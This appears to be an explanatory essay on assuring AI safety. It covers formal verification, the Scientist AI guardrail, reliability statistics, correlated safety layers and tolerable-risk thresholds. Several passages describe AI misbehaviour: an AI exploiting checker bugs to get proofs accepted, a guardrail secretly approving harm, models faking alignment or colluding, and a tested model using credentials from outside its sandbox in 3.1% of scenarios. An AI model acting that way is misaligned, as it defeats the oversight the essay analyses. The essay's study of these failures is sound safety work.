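Supporters suggest early applications that are much narrower than general intelligence. They include a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area or after a set time. In each case the specification is short, and most of what the world model must describe is a machine that people designed.

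### Where the research stands in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple launched. One part of it was meant to develop a general-purpose workflow for producing AI systems with guarantees, but the programme's web page now lists that part as cancelled.

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that frontier AI had advanced so fast that it made more sense to improve the mathematical tools than to pay for specialised AI systems to use them. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the toolkit should let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified products much faster and on a much larger scale. The main application is now cybersecurity, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser to the programme.

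None of this shows that the general approach has failed. But the programme has moved towards software, where a world model is easiest to write.

Proofs have become much easier to produce. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that study existing code, write specifications for it and prove theorems about it with almost no human labour. On three real codebases, the agents produced more than 1,200 theorems in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. Anthropic has announced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that runs to 13 million lines.

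When Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024, one of the main obstacles to their plan was the expert labour that proofs required. That obstacle is shrinking, but even a perfect prover cannot determine whether the company left its second database out of the world model.

### Where the residual risk goes

Suppose the verifier confirms that the chance of harm over some period is at most β, given the world model. Harm can still be more likely than that if the world model is wrong (W), if the specification omits the harm (S), or if the verifier is unsound, meaning that it accepts invalid proofs (V). Therefore

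P(harm) ≤ β + P(W) + P(S) + P(V).

This is a union bound. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are independent.

For illustration, let β be one in a billion and let the chance of a wrong model be 1%. Even with a perfect specification and verifier, the limit on the total risk is

0.000000001 + 0.01 = 0.010000001,

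which is about ten million times the proved figure. If the engineers improved the proof until β was one in a trillion, the total would fall by about one part in ten million. If they halved their doubt about the model, the total would fall by almost half. Adding a 0.1% chance that the specification omits the harm and a 0.001% chance that the verifier is unsound brings the limit to about 1.1%.

These are upper limits, and a wrong model does not always lead to harm. If only one wrong model in a thousand did, model error would contribute one in 100,000 to the risk instead of 1%. That is still 10,000 times the proved figure, and the "one in a thousand" would itself need evidence. A monitor and a tested backup would be part of that evidence.

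A tighter proof is worth having for a system that many people use for a long time, because the hourly risk accumulates. Suppose β is a rate of one in a billion per hour, and the 1% is the chance that the model contained an error from the start. After ten million hours of operation, which a fleet of 1,140 agents running continuously would reach in a year, the hourly risk also adds up to about 1%.

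A model can also go wrong during use. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a policy that provably meets its specification in a model that has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each of n steps. The policy then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million and the agent runs 100,000 commands, this bound is about 90%. Even if the proof within the model is perfect, the company has no guarantee for the other 10%.

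P(W) and P(S) include failures that nobody has described. The formula does not supply values for these terms, and the 1% above is invented. Software that people have already verified is the obvious place to look for better numbers.

### What has gone wrong in verified software

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, with a proof that the translation preserves what the source code means. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested it and several other compilers with randomly generated programs and found hundreds of bugs in total. The bugs in CompCert were outside the part that the proof covered. In about six years of processor time, they found no wrong translations by the verified part.

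In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers. They found 16 bugs, none in the verified protocols. Most were at the boundary with unverified code, where the proofs relied on false assumptions about things like the operating system (W). A few were in the specifications (S) or the verification tools (V).

Hardware can also break a proof's assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have compromised formally verified systems through the physical properties of the machines they ran on. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads one row of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents is still valid, but it no longer describes that computer. Side channels are subtler. A program may provably never output a secret key, yet take slightly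 longer to run for some keys than for others, so an attacker who times the program can work out the key. The proof doesn't rule this out because the model or the specification leaves out time.

A case from April 2026 shows both the strength and the limits of verification. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of zlib, a common data compression library, with unusual inputs. The verified code had no memory errors in 105 million runs. However, one input could make the program stop working, because nobody had written a specification that ruled this out. Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the proofs wrongly assumed to be correct, also had a memory error.

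Later in 2026, the checker itself failed. An August advisory on Openwall (2026), a computer security site, describes a flaw in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks whether a proof is valid. The flaw could cause the kernel to confuse one type of object with another. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean marking a very short, invalid proof of the theorem as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

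These flaws do not make existing proofs wrong. They matter more when an AI system writes the proofs, because training that rewards accepted proofs would also reward exploiting a bug in the checker. A second, independently written checker would help unless it had the same bug.

The record is encouraging about the code that proofs cover, but it does not give a value for P(W). The testers were looking for bugs, so their counts are not failure rates, and a compiler's environment is much simpler than an AI agent's.

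### Whether anyone can build a good enough world model

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) raises several objections to relying on proofs for AI safety. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a popular software-testing tool and likes formal verification, but thinks its supporters claim too much.

One objection is that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the model's rounded numbers as exact real numbers would simplify the mathematics, but the conclusions would describe a different system. Supporters mostly agree, which is why they want to verify the AI's proposed actions rather than its parameters. I think that answers the objection, but any guarantee then depends entirely on how accurately we describe what those actions do.

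Hatfield-Dodds calls this moving the problem around. Someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world, and might do better to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but not evidence that they are true.

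Andrew Dickson, another critic, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and never to physical events. For example, engineers verified the landing software of NASA's Perseverance rover, but they proved only that the software would not fail because of its own bugs. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes around a fifth of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about four-fifths of the risk.

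Defenders answer that a model can be accurate without being exact. If a model sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature, and the temperature does stay below it, a proof that relies on this limit is sound even though nobody knows the exact temperature. This works well where engineers can find limits that are true and narrow enough to be useful. Critics argue that nobody knows how to find such limits for the most worrying threats.

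Both sides use DNA as an example. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proving DNA safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Defenders say they never proposed this. A synthesiser could be limited to sequences that a biosafety board has approved, so the proof would concern only the machine and the list. Alternatively, biologists could check whether any of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell, and block every sequence that might. Both proposals are far easier than simulating a body. But the approved list excludes new sequences until the board has reviewed them, and the board can make mistakes. The test for cell entry would block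 some useful gene therapies and miss a sequence that produces a toxin. In the union bound, these proposals reduce P(W) but increase P(S).

Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans against humanity must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But people might not be able to read or check the AI's model. That model also needs to be accurate only about the plan the AI has chosen, while a safety model has to be right about every action the verifier might approve.

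Dickson also doubts that AI will help with any of this before it becomes dangerous. Progress in automated proof since then has only partly weakened that objection, because a model of a cell or a city also depends on measurements.

The last dispute is about scope. Some supporters suggest using AI to write formally verified software instead of building generally capable AI. Hatfield-Dodds expects such software to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, and notes that a simple loop can turn an AI tool into an agent. Supporters respond that a verifier can check a machine-learning system's outputs without replacing the system. They concede that chatbots are a poor fit, since nobody can formally specify safe conversation, and suggest power grids and supply chains instead. Many narrow guarantees could together provide broad coverage. Still, the proofs that look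 feasible are for narrow systems, even though general-purpose AI is what makes the case urgent. The maintenance agent falls between the two. Its company could hope to prove that the agent will not lose records, but not that its messages to customers will never mislead anyone.

### A guardrail that allows for several readings

Scientist AI, the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, is designed on the assumption that the specification will be ambiguous. It generates the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, then blocks any action that is too likely to violate at least one of them.

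Take the rule "never send data out of the company" again, and suppose the maintenance agent wants to send a crash report to a software vendor. If "data" means customer records, there is a 1% chance that the report contains some. If it means anything stored on the company's computers, the report certainly breaks the rule. Let the guardrail give this broader reading a 3% chance of being the intended one. The average risk is then

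0.97 × 1% + 0.03 × 100% ≈ 4%,

which would pass a threshold of 5%. A guardrail that respects every plausible reading would block the report, provided that it counts a 3% reading as plausible. This caution protects the company when its wording is unclear, but it also blocks a lot of ordinary work. And it offers no protection from a harm that violates none of the readings the system came up with.

The guardrail is a powerful AI, so it might have its own goals and deliberately approve harmful actions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to show that this is unlikely. Their system is a predictor that estimates how probable statements are, given a fixed set of data. Its training rewards it for matching the probabilities that the data support, and the reward never depends on what happens after someone acts on a prediction.

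The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by more than a set amount compared with withholding it. A rise in probability from one in a million to one in a thousand adds about 6.9 to the log-odds, so the rule can block an answer even when the risk is still small. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with this guardrail, using it would raise the log-odds of the harm above a second limit, which applies to the whole period of use.

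The main theorem states that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R.

The paper defines R by sorting all possible predictors into bands with similar training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

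The proof takes a few lines, and the hard part is showing that C and R are small. For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users, and the guardrail wrongly approves 100 messages to each. If 1% of predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and the result depends heavily on independence. If a single blind spot, such as underestimating the harm of flattery, caused all 10,000 mistakes, the share could be as high as 1%.

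For C, they argue that training gives dangerous predictors no advantage, because it never rewards a prediction for its consequences. This is plausible but hard to test. They acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either number in practice, and that searching for dangerous predictors could refute a claim that R is small but could not confirm it.

The theorem limits only the chance that the guardrail has harmful aims of its own, and the limit has no numerical value yet. It does not cover deliberate misuse, hidden instructions in the input, or errors caused by too little data or computing power. Its measure of danger depends on what the data support, so a predictor can pass as safe and still contribute to a hazard that does not appear in the data.

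### Proving one part and measuring the rest

In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) propose proving what engineers can prove about AI with a physical body, such as robots and self-driving cars, and putting a statistical limit on the rest. They think a proof for all situations takes too much computation, and that models cautious enough to include every rare case produce limits too loose to be useful.

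Let x be a scenario, meaning a sequence of events, and let f(x) be 1 if the system fails in it and 0 otherwise. Engineers choose a set of scenarios Ω that they can formally verify. They then need to show that

f(x) = 0 for every x in Ω, and the risk from scenarios outside Ω is below θ,

where θ is the risk that society will accept. This has the same form as the split between covered and uncovered situations, but now somebody has to put a number on the uncovered part.

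That number is the sum of the failure rate in simulated tests outside Ω, the sampling error from running a limited number of tests, the error from differences between the simulated system and the real one, and the error from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. If the sum is below θ, the risk is also below θ.

A robot might be allowed to fail on at most one item in 10,000, a threshold that He and colleagues mention. If it has no failures in 100,000 random simulated tests, the sampling error is at most about 3 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. If error in the simulated robot adds another 2 in 100,000 and error in the simulated environment adds 4, the total is 9 in 100,000, just under the limit of 10. If the environment added 6, the total would be 11, and the robot would miss the limit despite passing every test.

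This approach makes doubt about the world model explicit by including it in the bound, which a bare proof does not do. But that doubt is also the hardest part of the bound to calculate. He and colleagues say that the real distribution of scenarios is irregular and high-dimensional, which makes its distance from the simulated distribution hard to measure. They also exclude attacks on hardware and software.

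One proposal is to compare samples from the simulation with samples from real use, and improve the simulation where the two differ most. This should work well for common situations. But the comparison will miss an event that the simulation leaves out and that has not yet happened in real use, because it will appear in neither set of samples.

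## The safety engineers' case for tolerable risk

Many safety engineers assume that the AI component of a system will fail, and they design the equipment around it so that its failures rarely hurt anyone. Proofs and statistical bounds are instead meant to show that the AI system will seldom do harm. In the June 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby call the engineers' approach the dependability perspective and contrast it with attempts to make the AI component itself trustworthy. They expect most real systems to combine the two.

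Safety engineers aim for tolerable risk rather than zero risk. Whether they can show that they have achieved it depends largely on what testing can establish and on how often several safeguards fail for the same reason.

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers in this tradition distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect, an error is the wrong internal state that the defect produces, and a failure is a departure from what people expected of the system. For example, the maintenance agent has a fault if it has learned to treat any table with "temp" in its name as disposable. If it then schedules the deletion of "temp_orders", which holds live orders, the schedule is an error. The failure occurs when the agent deletes the orders.

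Fault avoidance, the main strategy for conventional aircraft software, means building the system without the defect. Fault tolerance means catching the error in time, for example with a separate program that holds every deletion for a day and checks whether anything still uses the table. Resilience means recovering after the failure, here by restoring the table from a backup.

Bloomfield and Rushby think fault avoidance cannot be the main strategy for AI because it requires near-complete understanding, which they consider infeasible for AI systems. They also call Guaranteed Safe AI speculative. They rely mostly on fault tolerance, and on resilience where society can withstand its mistakes and learn from them.

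Resilience cannot reverse every harm. A backup can restore deleted orders, but it cannot make customers' addresses secret again once the agent has published them. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that resilience does not directly apply where harm is existential or irreversible, although its methods can still help people notice near misses before a disaster. For such harm, safety depends almost entirely on preventing the failure and having good evidence that the prevention works.

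### Guards that do not need to know the cause

A guard is a component that checks what the AI is about to do and overrides it if necessary. Guards give the most assurance when they are simple enough for engineers to build and verify with conventional methods. For example, suppose an AI system flies a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can locate the drone, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back regardless of why the AI strayed.

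Bloomfield and Rushby use self-driving cars to describe a good reply to the argument that nobody can foresee every situation. A car can get into danger in a vast number of ways, but in the last second only a few responses are useful, mainly braking or swerving. A guard that always chose the right response would not need a list of causes.

Real guards fall short of this. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, tests by the American Automobile Association found that the emergency braking then on sale helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. Better guards usually need AI to perceive their surroundings, and that perception can fail too. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a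 vehicle, a bicycle or something else, so it never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same software would have had the same problem.

Conventional software can count how many records a command from the maintenance agent would delete, but it cannot reliably tell whether an error report contains somebody's address. The company can therefore guard strongly against lost records, which it could restore anyway, but only weakly against leaks, which it cannot undo.

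A guard also has the same limitation as the judge program that Melo and colleagues proposed, because someone has to specify what it should stop. For example, a cap on deletions won't prevent other kinds of harm that nobody thought to limit.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose testers run n cases and see no failures. If each case has the same chance p of failing, and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that the record leaves reasonably plausible, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

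(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 test cases without a failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails in fewer than about 3 cases in 10,000. If the true rate were higher, at least 95% of such 10,000-case tests would have included a failure.

Strigini (2021) cites a well-known application of this reasoning by the research organisation RAND. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more than about one person per 100 million miles, which is close to the rate for American drivers. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles an hour. A fleet of 2,000 could do it in under eight months, but the test would expose the public to cars not yet shown to be safe.

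The rule holds only if testers draw the cases at random from the deployment distribution and judge every result correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that typical AI benchmarks do not meet these conditions. The results must also be independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlations between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

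An average failure probability can also hide a situation in which failures are common. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components, estimates a separate failure probability for each kind of situation, which is more informative but leaves less evidence for each estimate. For example, 30,000 tests without a failure support an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the overall failure probability. If testers divide those tests equally among 100 situations, each situation gets 300 tests and a limit of only 1 in 100.

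A single failure raises the limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, provided that nobody changes the software. But engineers will normally want to repair the fault, which makes it a different program. The repair may have introduced a worse fault, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

### Even odds and 115,000 years

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a program with a clean record will go on working. They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate. Two numbers, a and b, describe what an observer believed about that rate before the test. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of at least t more is

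P = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a.

For an observer who knows nothing relevant in advance, this becomes

P = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system therefore has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, a 91% chance of another 100, and only a 9% chance of another 10,000.

Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that for testing alone to give even odds of a billion more hours without failure, engineers would first need a billion failure-free hours, or about 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, the testing would still take more than a century. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour would take three times as long.

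Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, came to the same conclusion at NASA. They also checked whether engineers could establish the required reliability sooner by finding and fixing bugs and projecting the improvement forward. They fitted a trend to data from six programs and calculated that, for five of them, finding the last bug that mattered would take more than 100,000 years.

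Frequent bugs show up first, so further gains in reliability take increasingly long to achieve. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the expected time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures and 1,054 units after 130. The expected time had grown less than fourfold, while the total running time had grown almost twelvefold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

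Testing also helps less when the risk is spread over many rare faults, as it may be with the combinations of subsystems in a self-driving car. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety. One system has 100 serious faults, each causing a failure once in 100 million uses. Another has 100,000, each causing a failure once in 100 billion uses. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, engineers will have seen practically all the faults in the first but only about 1% of those in the second.

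These results are over 30 years old, and computing has since become much cheaper. Butler and Finelli accepted that testers could establish extremely low failure rates for a system that acts rarely and can be tested quickly. An AI agent that makes a few important decisions a day might be such a system. If a simulated decision cost one cent, the three billion failure-free trials needed to establish a failure rate below one in a billion per decision would cost $30 million, which a large developer could afford. But, as with the simulated robot, the simulator's own errors would probably be much larger than one in a billion. Sampling methods that need fewer trials, such as the one Angell and colleagues propose, reduce the cost but not the simulator's errors.

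### How prior confidence changes the sum

Regulators certify aircraft without 115,000 years of testing. Engineers first examine how a system was designed and built until they have good reason to think it contains few or no faults. Testing then adds to their already strong confidence.

Conservative Bayesian inference combines the two. An assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 95% confident that this software has no faults". Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the most pessimistic result that any of them gives, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives such worst cases for the chance that software will keep running without failure.

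Bloomfield and Rushby give a rule of thumb: with 95% confidence that there are no faults, n clean hours make another 10n clean hours likely. A simple version of the calculation shows where this comes from. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the software never fails and a 5% chance that it fails at some unknown rate λ. After n clean hours, the chance of t more is

P = (0.95 + 0.05 · e^(−λ(n + t))) / (0.95 + 0.05 · e^(−λn)).

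The assessor then takes whichever λ makes P smallest.

| Belief before testing | Chance of another n clean hours | Chance of another 10n clean hours |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant knowledge | 50% | 9% |
| 95% confidence in no faults, worst case | 98.7% | 96.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from the belief rather than the test. Before any testing, someone who is 95% confident that software has no faults must think it at least 95% likely that the software will never fail. The clean record raises the probability of no failure in the next 10n hours to 96.4%. If the assessor had been only 50% confident, the same record would have given about 60%.

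By aviation standards, 95% is quite good for one system. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. So the important question is how anyone could justify the 95% figure.

One possible source of evidence is the developer's track record. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2), so reaching 95% would take 18 successes in a row. Each success would have to be an ultra-reliable system, which only very long use could confirm. The projects would also have to be similar, and nobody had a good way to measure that for software.

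The theory had still not been tested directly two decades later, when *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposed an experiment to validate it. The best evidence for the theory is airliners' very good safety record. Even so, Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that the 10⁻⁹ requirement for airliners excluded software faults. The industry that critics hold up as a model for AI had set a numerical requirement for the aircraft but relied on standards and expert judgement for the code.

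### Extending use in stages

A system can go into limited use before anyone has shown that it will survive a billion hours. A few copies might run for 100,000 hours in total in their first year. By the rule of thumb, 10,000 clean test hours are enough to support that, and ten copies can complete them in six weeks. If the first year is also clean, its 100,000 hours support a million hours in the next period. Exposure could grow tenfold each period and reach a billion hours in the fifth. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) developed this method, called bootstrapping, for self-driving cars in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, as a way to contain the risk while the evidence accumulates.

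Koopman objects that bootstrapping exposes the first users to more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but think bootstrapping is ethical if the estimated risk is tolerable from the start. Meeting that condition requires the prior confidence. Without it, 10,000 failure-free hours give only a 9% chance of getting through the first 100,000 hours without a failure.

The method also assumes that the future resembles the past, which is a serious difficulty for the maintenance agent. If the company replaces the underlying model twice a year, most of the agent's clean hours come from models no longer in use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises recent studies of self-driving cars that carry some evidence across a software update, either by assuming that the new version is an improvement or by relying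 on prior confidence that it has no faults. An AI developer could rarely guarantee either. A new model may be better on average and still fail in places where the old one did not.

Aviation has a system for learning from failures. Airlines report incidents promptly, investigators look for causes rather than someone to blame, and the regulator can order repairs or ground a fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a model by Peter Bishop in which repairing faults as they appear greatly improves long-run safety, even if some repairs are imperfect. Learning from failures in this way works if the early ones are survivable.

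### Whether a neural network can earn that confidence

Language models are known to make mistakes, so an assessor cannot credibly start from the claim that a trained network has no faults. The assessor could start from a narrower claim, such as 95% confidence that the agent will issue a destructive command less than once in a million tasks. The mathematics allows this, but the assessor still needs a reason to believe the claim.

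Engineers can have confidence in ordinary software because they can trace each requirement through the design to the code. Bloomfield and Rushby see no equivalent for machine learning, because developers have little control over what a network learns and little ability to inspect it. Choosing the training data carefully gives some control. For instance, a bank that worries about racial bias can remove race from the data, but the network may then use postcodes as a substitute. The bank could also run each application several times with a different race filled in and compare the decisions. Bloomfield and Rushby regard such checks as weak reasons for confidence, although together with valid statistical testing they might be enough where the stakes are modest. A company that builds on someone else's language model cannot choose the model's training data.

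They are pessimistic partly because they think language models have no real model of the world and will therefore fail often. They concede that world models may emerge implicitly, and AI has become far more capable since they wrote. But their argument does not depend on this view. If a system is right nearly every time but no one knows why, its record is the only evidence of its reliability, which again gives even odds.

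Zhao, Robu and colleagues say in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that prior knowledge helps if the vehicle's design allows strong expectations of safety. Engineers can have such expectations about a simple guard even when they have none about the network. The dependability approach is attractive mainly because it moves the claim to a component for which people can justify the 95%. This works for the drone in its block of airspace, but less well for general-purpose assistants, because nobody can list their hazards before knowing how people will use them.

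### Layers that fail together

If no single guard is good enough, engineers can use several. Suppose the company has three layers: the model's own training, a second AI system that reviews each action, and a conventional permission check. Each misses 1 dangerous action in 100. If they fail independently, all three miss the same action with probability

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Now suppose that one cause, such as a misleading description of what a command does, defeats all three layers once in 1,000 dangerous actions. The total becomes

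0.001 + 0.000001 ≈ 0.001,

which is about a thousand times worse. Making each layer ten times better at everything else would hardly change the result. Nor would adding a fourth layer that the same description also fools. The shared cause would be hard to spot, too, because it would account for only a tenth of each layer's misses.

Layers can fail together even if separate teams build them and never talk to each other, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 98% of dangerous actions are so obvious that every layer catches them, and each layer has an even chance of missing the remaining 2%. Each layer still misses 1 in 100 overall. But all three miss the same action with probability

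0.02 × 0.5³ = 0.0025,

which is 2,500 times the figure for independent layers. Littlewood and Strigini explain the dependence between separately written programs in this way: if one version fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so the next version is more likely to fail as well.

Experiments support this. In the best-known one, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Other experiments had the same result, though Littlewood and Strigini add that using several versions did improve reliability.

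Butler and Finelli showed why it is so difficult to measure how often layers fail together. If three versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours, and two or more fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed that the versions fail independently would calculate a joint failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is more than 300 times too low. To show that three layers together miss fewer than one dangerous action in a million, the company would need about three million trials of the whole arrangement without a miss, as it would for a single component. Layers did fail in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026, but one incident is not enough to estimate a rate.

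Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that nobody can validate strong claims of independence, though modest ones are feasible. They still recommend layers for a more limited purpose, as in nuclear plants, which have a control system, a limitation system that steps in when the plant leaves its normal range, and a shutdown system. The safety claim depends only on the shutdown system. The other two reduce the need for emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

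They are more doubtful about safeguards inside a language model. These safeguards depend on the same picture of the situation as the model's actions, so if that picture is wrong, both are likely to go wrong. They worry that as models improve, companies will drop external checks and rely on internal ones.

### Seven alignment techniques and what they share

Alignment researchers also talk about defence in depth, usually meaning the use of several training techniques at once. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether those techniques would fail under the same conditions. In their example, ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If the failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together 10% of the time, which is worse than using one technique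 that fails 1% of the time.

They chose seven techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them:

- Developers are unwilling to pay the cost of safety.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Narrow training, such as on insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Judging a task is not much easier than doing it.
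- Models generalise from their safety training in dangerous ways.

The table counts the verdicts in the conference version of the paper.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate outputs, and training rewards the preferred ones | 5 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI system does the rating, using written principles | 6 | 0 |
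| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | A system predicts and explains but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and a new system learns from the results | 2 | 0 |

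Of the 49 combinations, 27 count as failures. All seven techniques except Scientist AI are vulnerable to dangerous generalisation. The two kinds of feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation fit most easily into current practice, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Scientist AI and iterated amplification do better in theory, but Dung and Mai expect them to reduce performance so much that companies will be reluctant to use them. They see promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because together the two avoid nearly every weakness except dangerous generalisation.

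Dung and Mai reached these verdicts by reasoning rather than experiment, and some are close calls. The paper's text is harsher than its table in three places, and following the text would raise the count from 27 to 30. The table also doesn't show how likely each condition is, so nobody can calculate a joint failure rate from it. Still, it is good evidence against multiplying these techniques' failure rates together. Dung and Mai left out monitoring and other external controls, which safety engineers would add first because some of them do not depend on how a model was trained.

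### Tolerable risk and the ratings that developers give

Engineers still have to decide when to stop adding safeguards. British safety law requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces the law, divides risks into three bands in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). Risks in the top band are unacceptable whatever the benefits. In the bottom band, a risk of death of about 1 in a million per year is broadly acceptable. A risk in the middle band is tolerable only if reducing it further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. The suggested upper limit for the middle band is about 1 in 1,000 per year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them.

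"Grossly" makes the test stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under ALARP, an employer may well have to install a guard that costs £20,000 a year and prevents harm worth £10,000, because the cost is only double the benefit. An employer who has done everything practicable but whose risk is still above the upper limit has to stop the activity.

Using ALARP requires knowing roughly which band a risk is in. That is easy for the maintenance agent's outages but may be impossible for a catastrophe that has never happened. In that case, the instruction to do whatever is reasonably practicable no longer has an upper limit.

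Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that weak assurance would correspond to a failure rate of about 10⁻³, modest assurance to 10⁻⁶ and strong assurance to 10⁻⁹. For existential risks they mention 10⁻¹², though they call all these allocations speculative. If this were a rate per hour, demonstrating it by testing alone would take more than 100 million years.

AI developers mostly describe risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy, as Bloomfield and Rushby summarise it, sorted models into four levels, with labels such as "significantly higher risk" but no failure rates. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports some of the test results. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed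 environment for running software, the model used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

The 3.1% figure cannot be compared directly with 10⁻⁹. The testers built scenarios in which misbehaviour was easy, so the figure is not a rate of harm in ordinary use. It does show a large improvement on the older model. But because "low" has no unit, a regulator cannot use it to work out whether to expect a serious incident once in a hundred years or once in ten thousand, or how that changes when ten times as many people use the model.

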